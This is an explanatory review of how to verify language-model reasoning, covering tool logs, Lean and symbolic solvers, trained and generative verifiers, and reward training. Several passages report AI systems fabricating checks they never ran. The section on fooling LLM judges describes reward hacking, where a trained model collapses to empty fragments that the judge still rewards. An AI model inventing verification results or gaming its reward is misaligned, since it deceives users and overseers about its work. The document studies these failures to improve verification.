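| Did it test the right property? | Nothing directly, though a reader can inspect the code |
| Is the output correct? | Nothing |
| Is "verified" a fair description? | Nothing, until someone compares the wording with the entries |

A missing entry is evidence of fabrication only if the log records every tool call. An agent that hands work to subagents or opens other sessions may have run a check that its own log doesn't contain. A log also provides no evidence about checks done purely in text.

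*Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports whether the records are intact separately from whether they support the agent's claims. It also notes that detailed logs can retain sensitive material from the documents and databases an agent has read. Storing only hashes would reduce that risk but make it harder to work out from the log what happened.

A genuine call may also answer a different question from the one the user asked. In another of Gurram's experiments, the harness secretly replaced one argument of an agent's first call with a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. When the altered call ran without errors, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% when the same models did the same tasks without interference. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the right value. When the agent misses the change, the log contains a real call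 and its real output, and the answer may quote that output exactly. The mistake is visible only if someone compares the city in the log with the city in the question.

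## How much more do symbolic solvers and proof assistants guarantee?

A passing test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Symbolic solvers and proof assistants can establish that a conclusion holds in every case its premises allow. When Gemini-2.5-Flash searched for sets of six consecutive integers, it checked starting numbers only up to a limit, but a formal proof could have covered every starting number.

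A language model first translates a problem, or a single step of reasoning, into a formal language whose symbols have exact meanings. A symbolic solver or proof assistant then decides whether the conclusion follows. It runs the test, returns the result and often determines the verdict too, so it can do more of the check than a Python interpreter does. But the translation determines which property is tested, and the model usually writes the translation.

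A *constraint solver* takes a list of conditions and tries to find values that meet all of them or prove that none exist. A *first-order prover* works with statements about "every" and "some" object and tries to derive the conclusion from the premises. *Lean* is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every inference and rejects the proof if any fails.

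### A correct verdict on the wrong rule

Suppose that in a certain hospital every medicine containing penicillin has a red label, and that a bottle on the shelf has no red label. A model answers that the bottle contains no penicillin. To check this, it writes:

- Rule: for every *x*, if Penicillin(*x*), then Red(*x*).
- Fact: not Red(bottle).
- Claim: not Penicillin(bottle).

The solver adds Penicillin(bottle), the opposite of the claim, to the rule and the fact, and looks for a way to make all three true. The rule then gives Red(bottle), which contradicts the fact. Since the three can't all be true, the claim follows from the rule and the fact.

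The model might instead reverse the rule and write "for every *x*, if Red(*x*), then Penicillin(*x*)". A bottle with penicillin and no red label is consistent with this rule, so the solver reports that the claim does not follow, and a correct answer fails the check. The reversed rule can also confirm a wrong answer. If another bottle has a red label, the solver will prove that it contains penicillin, although the hospital may also use red labels for other drugs.

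In all these cases, the solver reached the right verdict on the formulas it received. A proof therefore doesn't protect against an error that appears in both the model's answer and the formula, such as a misreading of the rule.

### From solving problems to filtering solutions

Researchers first used this method to answer questions. *Logic-LM* (2023) has a language model translate a logic problem and its goal into symbolic language, passes the result to a deterministic solver, and turns the solver's output back into ordinary words. The paper claims that the reasoning is faithful only if the translation is correct.

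In *SatLM* (2023), the model sees a few examples and then writes a specification for a constraint solver. The specification lists what must be true and the solver works out the answer, whereas a *PAL*-style program must spell out the calculation. The model also copies the original wording into comments beside the formulas, which the researchers found made the translations more accurate. A reader can use these comments to compare each formula with its source.

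*LINC* (2023) uses first-order provers and reports substantial gains in answer accuracy in nearly every setting it tested. Its mistakes differed greatly in kind and frequency from those of models reasoning in text. This is useful for checking because comparing two methods that fail on different problems can expose errors in either.

*Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) moved from solving problems to checking solutions a model had already written. It translates informal solutions to quantitative problems into Isabelle, an older proof assistant, and uses the formal checks to filter them. PROVE later filtered solutions similarly with Python programs. In both methods, a wrong solution can pass if the translation repeats its mistake.

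### Checking single steps in Lean

A whole solution can be hard to formalise, so some newer systems check one step at a time. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits each solution into steps and has GPT-4o write a Lean statement for each one. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the conclusion. A separate model trained to write Lean proofs then tries to prove the statement.

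Each step ends in one of four states:

- it needs no check, for example because it only repeats or summarises;
- the translation into Lean failed;
- the translation succeeded and the prover found a proof;
- the translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

The last state is ambiguous because the step may be wrong, a faulty translation may have turned a correct step into a false statement, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Liu, Yuan and colleagues therefore score each solution instead of rejecting it because one step lacks a proof. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1, which they combine with a score from a process verifier. They choose the highest-scoring of five solutions as the answer.

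The provers proved more than 80% of the formal statements within a limited number of attempts. That figure excludes reasoning steps that GPT-4o skipped or failed to translate. Liu, Yuan and colleagues note that ideas from geometry and combinatorics may be hard to express in Lean.

The study reports a significant improvement in the accuracy of the selected answers on school and college mathematics. But Lean guarantees only the individual proofs, while the final score is a learned estimate that no proof supports. The study did not count fabricated checks.

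Step checking has another weakness, which the running example makes plain. A translator could express the wrong count of integers divisible by 3 or by 5 in either of these ways:

```lean
theorem sum_step : 33 + 20 = 53 := by sorry

theorem count_step :
  ((Finset.Icc 1 100).filter (fun n => 3 ∣ n ∨ 5 ∣ n)).card = 53 := by sorry
```

`sorry` marks a missing proof. Lean will accept a proof of `sum_step` because the addition is correct. The other statement is that 53 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, which is false because there are only 47. Only this second translation captures the faulty inference, so a system that formalised just the arithmetic would confirm the step.

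Lean can also confirm part of an incomplete proof. Lean proofs usually consist of *tactics*, commands that each advance the argument. According to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a tactic that produces no error is sound as a local step even if later tactics fail or parts of the goal remain open. A model's report that "Lean accepted these steps" may therefore be true even though the proof is unfinished.

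Having the model write complete Lean proofs can work badly. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained a model to reason in words and then write a full Lean proof. Only 13.77% of its attempts on one set of logic problems earned the reward for a verified proof, and 4.35% on a harder set. The proofs that compiled usually consisted of a single command that invoked Lean's automation and had little to do with the written reasoning. The model also scored lower on answer accuracy and reasoning soundness than a model trained without the proofs.

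A one-line proof can be valid and support the statement without showing whether the model's own argument for it was good.

### Translations that repair the mistake

Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the sentence it came from. Comparing it with an expert's translation is reliable but slow and expensive. *HERMES* (2025) automates the check. It compiles the Lean statement for each step, translates the statement back into ordinary language, and has a language model judge whether the two versions are equivalent. A prover receives the statement only after it passes. If the judge rejects the translation, the system can try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

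The weak point is the judge, which may overlook the same missing condition as the translator.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests translators without relying on a judge for every output. It takes reasoning steps known to be correct, changes each one slightly to make it wrong, and has a translator put both versions into Lean. A faithful translator should turn a correct step into a true statement and an incorrect step into a false one. A prover then tries to prove each statement and its negation.

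| Original step | Lean statement is true | Lean statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | As it should be | The translator introduced an error |
| Wrong | The translator silently corrected the error | As it should be |

Silent correction is especially harmful in a check because the translator removes the error that the check should find. One correct step involved a number *x* with 3ˣ = 5 and gave the value 45, while an altered version gave 51. Kimina, a specialised translator, declared *x* a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so Lean could accept the false value as proved.

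The benchmark has 12,784 pairs of correct and altered steps from 1,179 solutions, which range from school problems to olympiad mathematics. Another 2,298 steps, about 15% of the original total, only introduced notation or assigned a value, so a prover had nothing to check. GPT-5.2 made the alterations. Three language models judged 97.8% of them to be wrong, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgements on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

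Cornish and colleagues combine three kinds of failure into one score:

*U* = ½*E* + ½*C* + *F*,

where *E* is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refutes, *C* is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves, and *F* is the share of all steps, correct and altered, for which the translator produces no usable Lean. With *E* = 5%, *C* = 30% and *F* = 10%, for instance, *U* is 27.5%. The true share of unfaithful translations can only be higher, apart from the small effect of alterations that left a step correct. The prover may fail to settle a statement, and a translation can be true or false as required and still say something different from the original.

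All four specialised translators showed high rates of silent correction. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also silently corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. It still had the best combined score because it rarely introduced errors or failed to produce usable Lean. The other three failed to produce usable Lean for 10% or more of the steps on each of the harder sets. *C* is therefore more informative than *U* for choosing a translator to check reasoning.

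Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that can be proved. This is plausible, and four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) did it less. But these models are also much larger than the specialised translators, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

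Repeating the test with cruder, rule-based alterations gave broadly similar results. The main exception was Goedel, where the share of altered steps the prover could prove rose by roughly 9–11 percentage points on the harder problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that cruder errors are easier to notice and repair. The rules also sometimes leave a step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", which may explain part of the rise.

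These experiments measure how well translations preserve errors, which limits how accurate a verdict can be. They include no fabricated checks and don't report how the translators would affect answer accuracy.

Software can catch some bad translations directly. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds numerical checks, which look for mismatches in the values a statement implies, and vacuity checks, which look for theorems that hold only trivially, like the one about 3ˣ = 5. In its experiments, the checks found errors that every language-model judge had missed, including some in the original mathematical texts. The full method also accepted fewer wrong translations than the alternatives. The checks apply only to theorems with values that software can calculate or to complete proofs, and the full pipeline still includes human review.

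### What Lean settled in OpenAI's manuscripts

The largest public example of these limits comes from research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs of some of them. The release contained 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

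OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

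A complete Lean proof can't contain an invalid inference of this kind. Anyone with the files can also recompile them, so exposing a fabricated check wouldn't require a log from OpenAI.

Readers still need to check several things, beginning with the theorem's statement. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In the counting example, replacing "or" (∨) with "and" (∧) would leave only the six multiples of 15. A proof that there are six would compile in Lean, and a reader who checked only that it compiled would not notice the change.

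The statement also depends on definitions that may be elsewhere in the file. If someone defined "the integers up to 100" to exclude 100, the theorem could look correct and still give a count of 46. Even standard operations can mislead a newcomer. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so an equation copied from a textbook may mean something else in Lean.

A Lean proof also depends on axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Lean's own libraries rely on a few standard ones, but an author can add more. If an author adds an unproved conjecture as an axiom, the file will still compile, but a theorem that depends on it is guaranteed only if the conjecture is true. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem depends on, including any gap filled with `sorry`. Readers can find added assumptions quickly this way, but judging whether one is acceptable takes mathematical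 knowledge.

Lean doesn't check the parts of a result that nobody has formalised. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results had been formalised. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the release to prove correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. Coverage may also vary a lot by field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, of which seven seemed relevant to him and only one had formal verification.

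Even when a result has a Lean proof, the argument in its paper may be unchecked. In September, before the large release, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not verified the argument that most mathematicians would read.

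Checking a statement, its definitions and its axioms is usually far less work than refereeing a long proof, and it is easier still when someone other than the person who wants the proof wrote the statement. The research organisation Epoch AI has a benchmark of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it took 50 of the benchmark's 68 statements from Google's Formal Conjectures project, a collection of conjectures already written in Lean. Epoch AI had a model translate the other 18 and warns that some of these may contain errors, although they passed its first review.

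### Outside mathematics

In mathematics, a proof checker removes the doubt about whether a conclusion follows, which remains after any number of tests or any review by another model. The same holds for a contract, a timetable or a medical rule once someone has written it as exact conditions. Writing those conditions is most of the difficulty, because ordinary language leaves out some that people supply without thinking.

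Suppose a patient's chart lists allergies to latex and aspirin. A nurse would normally conclude that the patient has no recorded allergy to penicillin, because the chart would mention it. The nurse is making what logicians call a *closed-world* assumption, that whatever doesn't follow from the available facts is false. Lean's logic has no such assumption, so if the premises mention only latex and aspirin, Lean can prove neither that penicillin is on the list nor that it isn't.

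*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) ran into this mismatch when it used Lean to check answers in a reasoning benchmark built on the closed-world assumption. In a sample of 187 questions, Lean's verdicts matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. The low match rate doesn't show that Lean's reasoning was faulty, because "false" had a different meaning in Lean than in the benchmark.

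The paper suggests two remedies. Lean could confirm only the "true" answers while a simpler program, which applies the rules until nothing new follows, handles the "false" ones. Alternatively, the translation could include an axiom that anything the premises don't establish is false. With that axiom, Lean could prove that penicillin is not on the patient's list, but the proof would assume the chart is complete, which someone would have to check with the patient or the doctor who filled it in.

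## What does a separately trained verifier add, and what can fool it?

Solvers and proof assistants can check only what someone has put into exact symbols. A trained verifier is a language model, separate from the one that wrote the solution, that reads a question and a proposed solution in ordinary words and estimates whether the solution is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts learned verifiers, which predict whether a step is correct, with programmatic tests, which check it.

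### Learning from final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out a method that most later work builds on. The same paper introduced GSM8K. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model, the *generator*, briefly on about 7,500 school problems with worked solutions.
2. Have the generator write 100 new solutions to each problem.
3. Label each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.
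4. Train a second model on the labelled solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct.

For a new question, the generator again writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. This procedure, called *best-of-N*, works without a reference answer. Developers can also use the scores as rewards to train the generator further.

A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size answered slightly more GSM8K problems correctly than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a thirtyfold increase in model size. But the smaller models wrote and scored 100 solutions per problem, which takes roughly seven times the computation of one answer from the large model. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems that a 1.3-billion-parameter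 model answered correctly from 68.2% to 81.5%.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that their 2021 verifiers often relied on coarse signs of a solution's quality instead of checking it thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and even a verifier much smaller than its generator was useful.

Adding candidates also helped only up to about 400 solutions per problem. Accuracy then fell, probably because a larger batch contains more wrong solutions that fool the verifier. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but gets a near-perfect score. A batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing such a solution, and a batch of 3,200 has about a 96% chance. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions reduces the effect of any single wrong one.

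Labels based on final answers also miss faults that don't change the answer. Suppose a solution to the counting problem finds 34 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 7 multiples of both. Two of these numbers are wrong, but 34 + 20 − 7 is 47, so the solution is labeled "correct". A fabricated check doesn't change the label either, so training on these labels doesn't teach a verifier to score such checks lower, unless they happen to accompany wrong answers.

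### Labelling each step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label the steps of solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to and including the first mistake. In the wrong count of 53, the steps "there are 33 multiples of 3" and "there are 20 multiples of 5" would each get a positive label, and "so 53 integers are divisible by 3 or 5" would get a negative one. An outcome label would only mark the whole solution as wrong, without identifying the mistaken step.

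The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current verifier scored highly, because the verifier must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

The resulting process verifier gives each step a probability of being correct. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

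score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

When step scores are multiplied, ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution a score of 0.60, while five give 0.77. A solution that spells out more steps can therefore lose to a shorter one even if each step looks equally sound.

Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among many solutions from the same generator. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers.

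| Way of choosing the answer | 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 234 questions from newer exams, 100 solutions each |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome verifier | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process verifier | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On the newer exams, the outcome verifier did slightly better overall than voting, which takes the most common answer. That lead came entirely from competition mathematics, and the verifier did worse than voting in calculus, chemistry and physics. The process verifier beat voting in all four subjects, although each had fewer than 100 questions.

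The main comparison isn't quite fair, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process verifier, in place of human labellers, labelled the same sets of solutions in different ways. Step labels still gave the best results. Outcome labels from the large verifier also worked better than labels based on comparing final answers, probably because the verifier could mark down solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

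An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) found little difference between the two kinds of training on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from MATH, along with a stronger model and far more human labels, any of which could explain the different result.

Human step labels are expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper approach in which a model continues the solution many times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. This label measures whether the problem is still solvable after the step, not exactly whether the step is correct. After the false step "so there are 53 such integers", some continuations might correct for the overlap and reach the reference answer, which would give that step a label above zero.

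Process verifiers can also fail on unfamiliar problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that existing process verifiers typically did not generalise to mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. On the harder problems, these verifiers did worse than general models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

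### Writing an analysis before the verdict

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes an analysis of a solution, ending with a yes or no on whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the verifier gives to "Yes", and the researchers averaged it over 32 analyses of each solution.

In one GSM8K problem, a man replaces his $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and two other services that cost $10 each, less 20% for buying them together. One solution used $10 as the price of the pair instead of each service, so it subtracted $8 instead of $16 and gave his savings as $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier, which only outputs a number, scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the pair, found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

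A 9-billion-parameter generative verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among 16 solutions. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, raised accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32. Both gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include the benefit of having many solutions to choose from. The trained verifiers also outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that Zhang and colleagues prompted to judge solutions without further training.

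On MATH, the generative verifier needed about 5 solutions to match a conventional verifier's result with 32. However, it wrote 32 analyses of each solution, about 160 in total, while the conventional verifier read each of its 32 solutions once, so the overall saving is smaller than the reduction in solutions.

The three kinds of verifier compare as follows:

| | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Generative verifier |
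|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Right or wrong for each solution, usually from its final answer | Right or wrong for each step, from people or sampled continuations | Written analyses that end in a verdict |
| Output | One score | A score for each step | An analysis and a verdict |
| Cost of labels | Low, if reference answers exist | High with people; many extra solutions without them | A model must write the analyses, and someone must filter them |
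| Cost of each check | One reading of the solution | One reading of the solution | A new text, often several |

The categories overlap, because a verifier can write an analysis of a whole solution or of each step. *ScalePRM* (2025), for instance, trains models to give a yes or no on the final answer, a verdict on every step, or a written reason followed by a verdict on every step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) notes that a scoring verifier uses a fixed amount of computation, while a generative one can use more on a hard case by writing a longer analysis.

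A verifier's written analysis gives readers something to inspect, but it is still text generated by a model. If a verifier without tools writes "running the code gives 16", it has fabricated a check, as the model that wrote the solution also can. Using a separate verifier means that a different model judges the answer, but unless the code is actually run, a language model is still making up the test result. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts, but not how often the analyses contained invented checks.

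The training can reward a bad analysis. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the GSM8K solutions and the analyses used to train the verifier. The researchers kept an analysis only if its verdict was right, but a flawed analysis can pass this test because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. They reduced this problem by showing Gemini a solution with the correct final answer while it wrote each analysis, which raised the accuracy of the answers chosen by a 7-billion-parameter verifier from 87.8% to 91.7%. They acknowledge that the analyses may still contain errors.

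Better training analyses appear to matter a great deal. For two word-manipulation tasks, a program wrote the training analyses, so they were reliable, and the verifier chose answers almost as well as a perfect verifier would have.

### Giving the verifier a code interpreter

*GenPRM* (2025) adds code execution to a generative process verifier. For each step of a solution, the verifier writes an analysis and code, software runs the code, and the verifier judges the step from the output. For the solution that counted 53, the verifier could run the loop over all the integers, get 47 and reject the last step. Shared errors remain possible because the verifier still chooses which property to test. It also interprets the output itself, whereas T1 used the program's printed verdict directly.

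*AgentV-RL* (2026) gives its verifier Python for programming tasks and web search for factual questions. To test the verifier outside mathematics, the study measures how often it correctly judges sampled answers without seeing the reference answer. This measures verdict accuracy more directly than a best-of-N score does.

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses several prompted models instead of a trained verifier. One model turns a solution into an ordered list of claims. A second checks the claims one by one and can call SymPy (software for algebra), Z3 (a constraint solver) or Python. When a claim fails, the system stops checking, summarises the evidence and has another model rework the solution from that point.

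The list can include claims that the solution never states. Suppose a problem asks for all the real roots of an equation, and a solution gives 2 and −1. Substituting them into the equation confirms that both are roots, but can't show whether any are missing. If the solution had to solve *x*² = 4 along the way, checking the claim "all solutions of *x*² = 4 have been found" would reveal the missing root, −2.

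The method averaged 63.8% answer accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems and four models, compared with 50.3% for the best alternative tested. Because the comparison is between whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the 13.5-point gap came from running code and how much from dividing the solution into claims or correcting it repeatedly. The verifying model also judges simple logical claims without tools, so part of a check that appears to use tools may be only text the model generated.

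Zou and colleagues prove that a solution is correct and complete if every claim passes, provided that the claims cover everything the problem requires and each local check is reliable. The system doesn't guarantee either condition. If it reaches its limit on attempts, the user receives the latest corrected solution without a further check.

A language model's judgement is still useful when code can check the work. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared three ways of judging agents in simulated software environments. A language model judging alone gave the weakest results. Code that inspected changes in the database did better, but flaws in the simulation could make it reject successful work. A language model given the evidence the code collected did best.

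### What is an acceptance worth?

A user can trust a verifier's acceptance more when a larger share of the answers it checks are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers to fairly easy questions, 60 of them correct, and for 100 answers to hard questions, 10 of them correct.

| | 60 of 100 answers correct | 10 of 100 answers correct |
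|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 54 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 87% | 33% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 84% | 99% |
| Verdict accuracy | 86% | 81% |

The verifier works equally well in both columns, and its verdict accuracy hardly changes. But on the hard questions, two out of three answers it accepts are wrong, because many more of the answers it checks are wrong to begin with. Its rejections become more reliable.

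In general, if a share *b* of the answers is correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate *q* and wrong ones at rate *f*, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

*bq* / (*bq* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A developer can estimate *q* and *f* on problems with reference answers, but *f* may change when the verifier judges a different model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 verifiers judge solutions from 15 generators. With more capable generators, the verifiers accepted nearly all of the correct answers but detected a smaller share of the wrong ones. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, and stronger models do so less.

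An error rate measured on a weak model's mistakes may therefore be too low for a stronger model's. If *f* were 40% instead of 20% in the hard column, only 20% of the accepted answers would be correct. A stronger model would also solve more of the problems, which would raise that share. But developers are likely to want a verifier most on problems that even a strong model usually gets wrong.

### Mistakes that both models make

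A second verifier can make an acceptance more reliable if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second verifier has the same error rates on the hard questions, and the user trusts only answers that both accept. If their errors are independent, about 8.1 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones remain, so 69% are correct instead of 33%. If the second verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, 14.4 wrong ones remain and only 36% are correct, so it adds almost nothing.

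A generator and its verifier could also make the same error if both inherit a misreading from a common base model. Cobbe and colleagues usually started the verifier from a copy of the trained generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original language model. They suspect that familiarity with the generator's way of writing made its solutions easier to score. In the large experiments of Lightman and colleagues, the generator and the verifiers all came from GPT-4.

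Measuring how often this happens takes some care, because a verifier that accepts many of its own model's errors may be just as lenient with other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, has each model judge wrong answers from itself and from the others without knowing which model wrote them. The analysis then adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how persuasive each generator's errors are. If a model still tends to accept its own errors after this adjustment, that would be evidence that it makes the same errors as a verifier and as a generator.

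Evidence from question answering suggests that using a verifier from another model family helps modestly. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that interpret images and text. The correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one measure, the 17 models together provided as much information as fewer than three independent models would. These figures are only a rough guide to verifiers, because some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for every model, and the study measured how models answer questions rather than how they judge answers.

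*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows theoretically that if every check uses the same verifier, reliability rises at first and then reaches a ceiling, because some errors pass every time. The paper recommends testing two rounds of checks on known errors from the generator that will be used. If the verdicts on those errors are strongly correlated, it is better to add a different kind of model or a tool than to run more rounds. The same ceiling limits what Zhang and colleagues could gain by averaging 32 analyses. Averaging removes occasional slips, but a condition that the verifier consistently overlooks will be missing from nearly all the analyses.

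### Accepting answers with nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic failure. The researchers were training a model with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that compared each response with the reference answer. The training collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and were often just a phrase that introduces a solution, but the judge kept rewarding them.

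The judge did not have to solve the problem, since it was given the correct answer. To see how common the failure was, Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the empty responses, and how accurate their verdicts were on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary answers.

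| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.65% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |
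| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% |

General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B are verifiers trained for this kind of comparison, and the others are general-purpose models. Accuracy on ordinary answers is almost useless for detecting this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B differ by less than 0.2 points in that accuracy, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the empty responses, while Master-RM-7B accepted almost none.

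To fix this weakness, the researchers trained Master-RM-7B on the 160,000 judged responses used to train Multi-sub RM, plus 20,000 new examples. They made the new examples by having GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions, keeping only the first sentence of each, and labelling it "no". These sentences typically only announce what the solution will do. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

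The untrained Qwen2.5-7B, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B share a base model, so comparing them shows what each stage of training contributed. Ordinary verifier training accounted for most of the average improvement, lowering the acceptance rate for empty responses from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added fragments lowered it further to 0.1%. The fragments mattered more in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did not clearly make the verifier worse at judging ordinary answers, since accuracy fell by about half a point on VerifyBench but rose by almost two points on a harder version.

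Asking the judge to reason first was not a reliable alternative. With written reasoning and a vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions worked much better in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. On a set of more general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge often needs to see such questions to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

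These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reject empty responses more reliably. But when any fixed verifier supplies the reward, the model being trained has many chances to find the verifier's remaining faults. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a process verifier's scores can learn to exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes one way to address this problem by training the generator and verifier together, so that the verifier keeps learning from the generator's current output.

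Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), which examines errors across responses to the same question, cites an analysis in which training moves in the right direction as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. By that standard, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones is good enough. But the analysis assumes the errors are independent. If the verifier accepts a particular kind of empty response nearly every time, the model can collect the reward by repeating it, as happened in the collapsed training run.

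Zhao and colleagues repaired only the judge's tendency to accept phrases that open a solution. They suggest that later work should also examine phrases near the end, including those that signal reflection or self-verification. A model can write "I have checked this with a script" without having run one, and they did not test whether such a line would make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

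## Can reinforcement learning reward a model for judging its own answers accurately?

A model can learn to judge its own answers without a separate verifier. Rewarding it only for correct answers doesn't reliably teach it this skill. In one experiment from *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only to solve mathematics problems lowered its accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%. Several groups have therefore added a second reward for accurate judgments, based on the same reference answers as the reward for solving.

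### One reference answer, two rewards

Training with both rewards repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes a solution.
2. A program compares the final answer with the reference answer and records *c* = 1 if they match and *c* = 0 if they don't.
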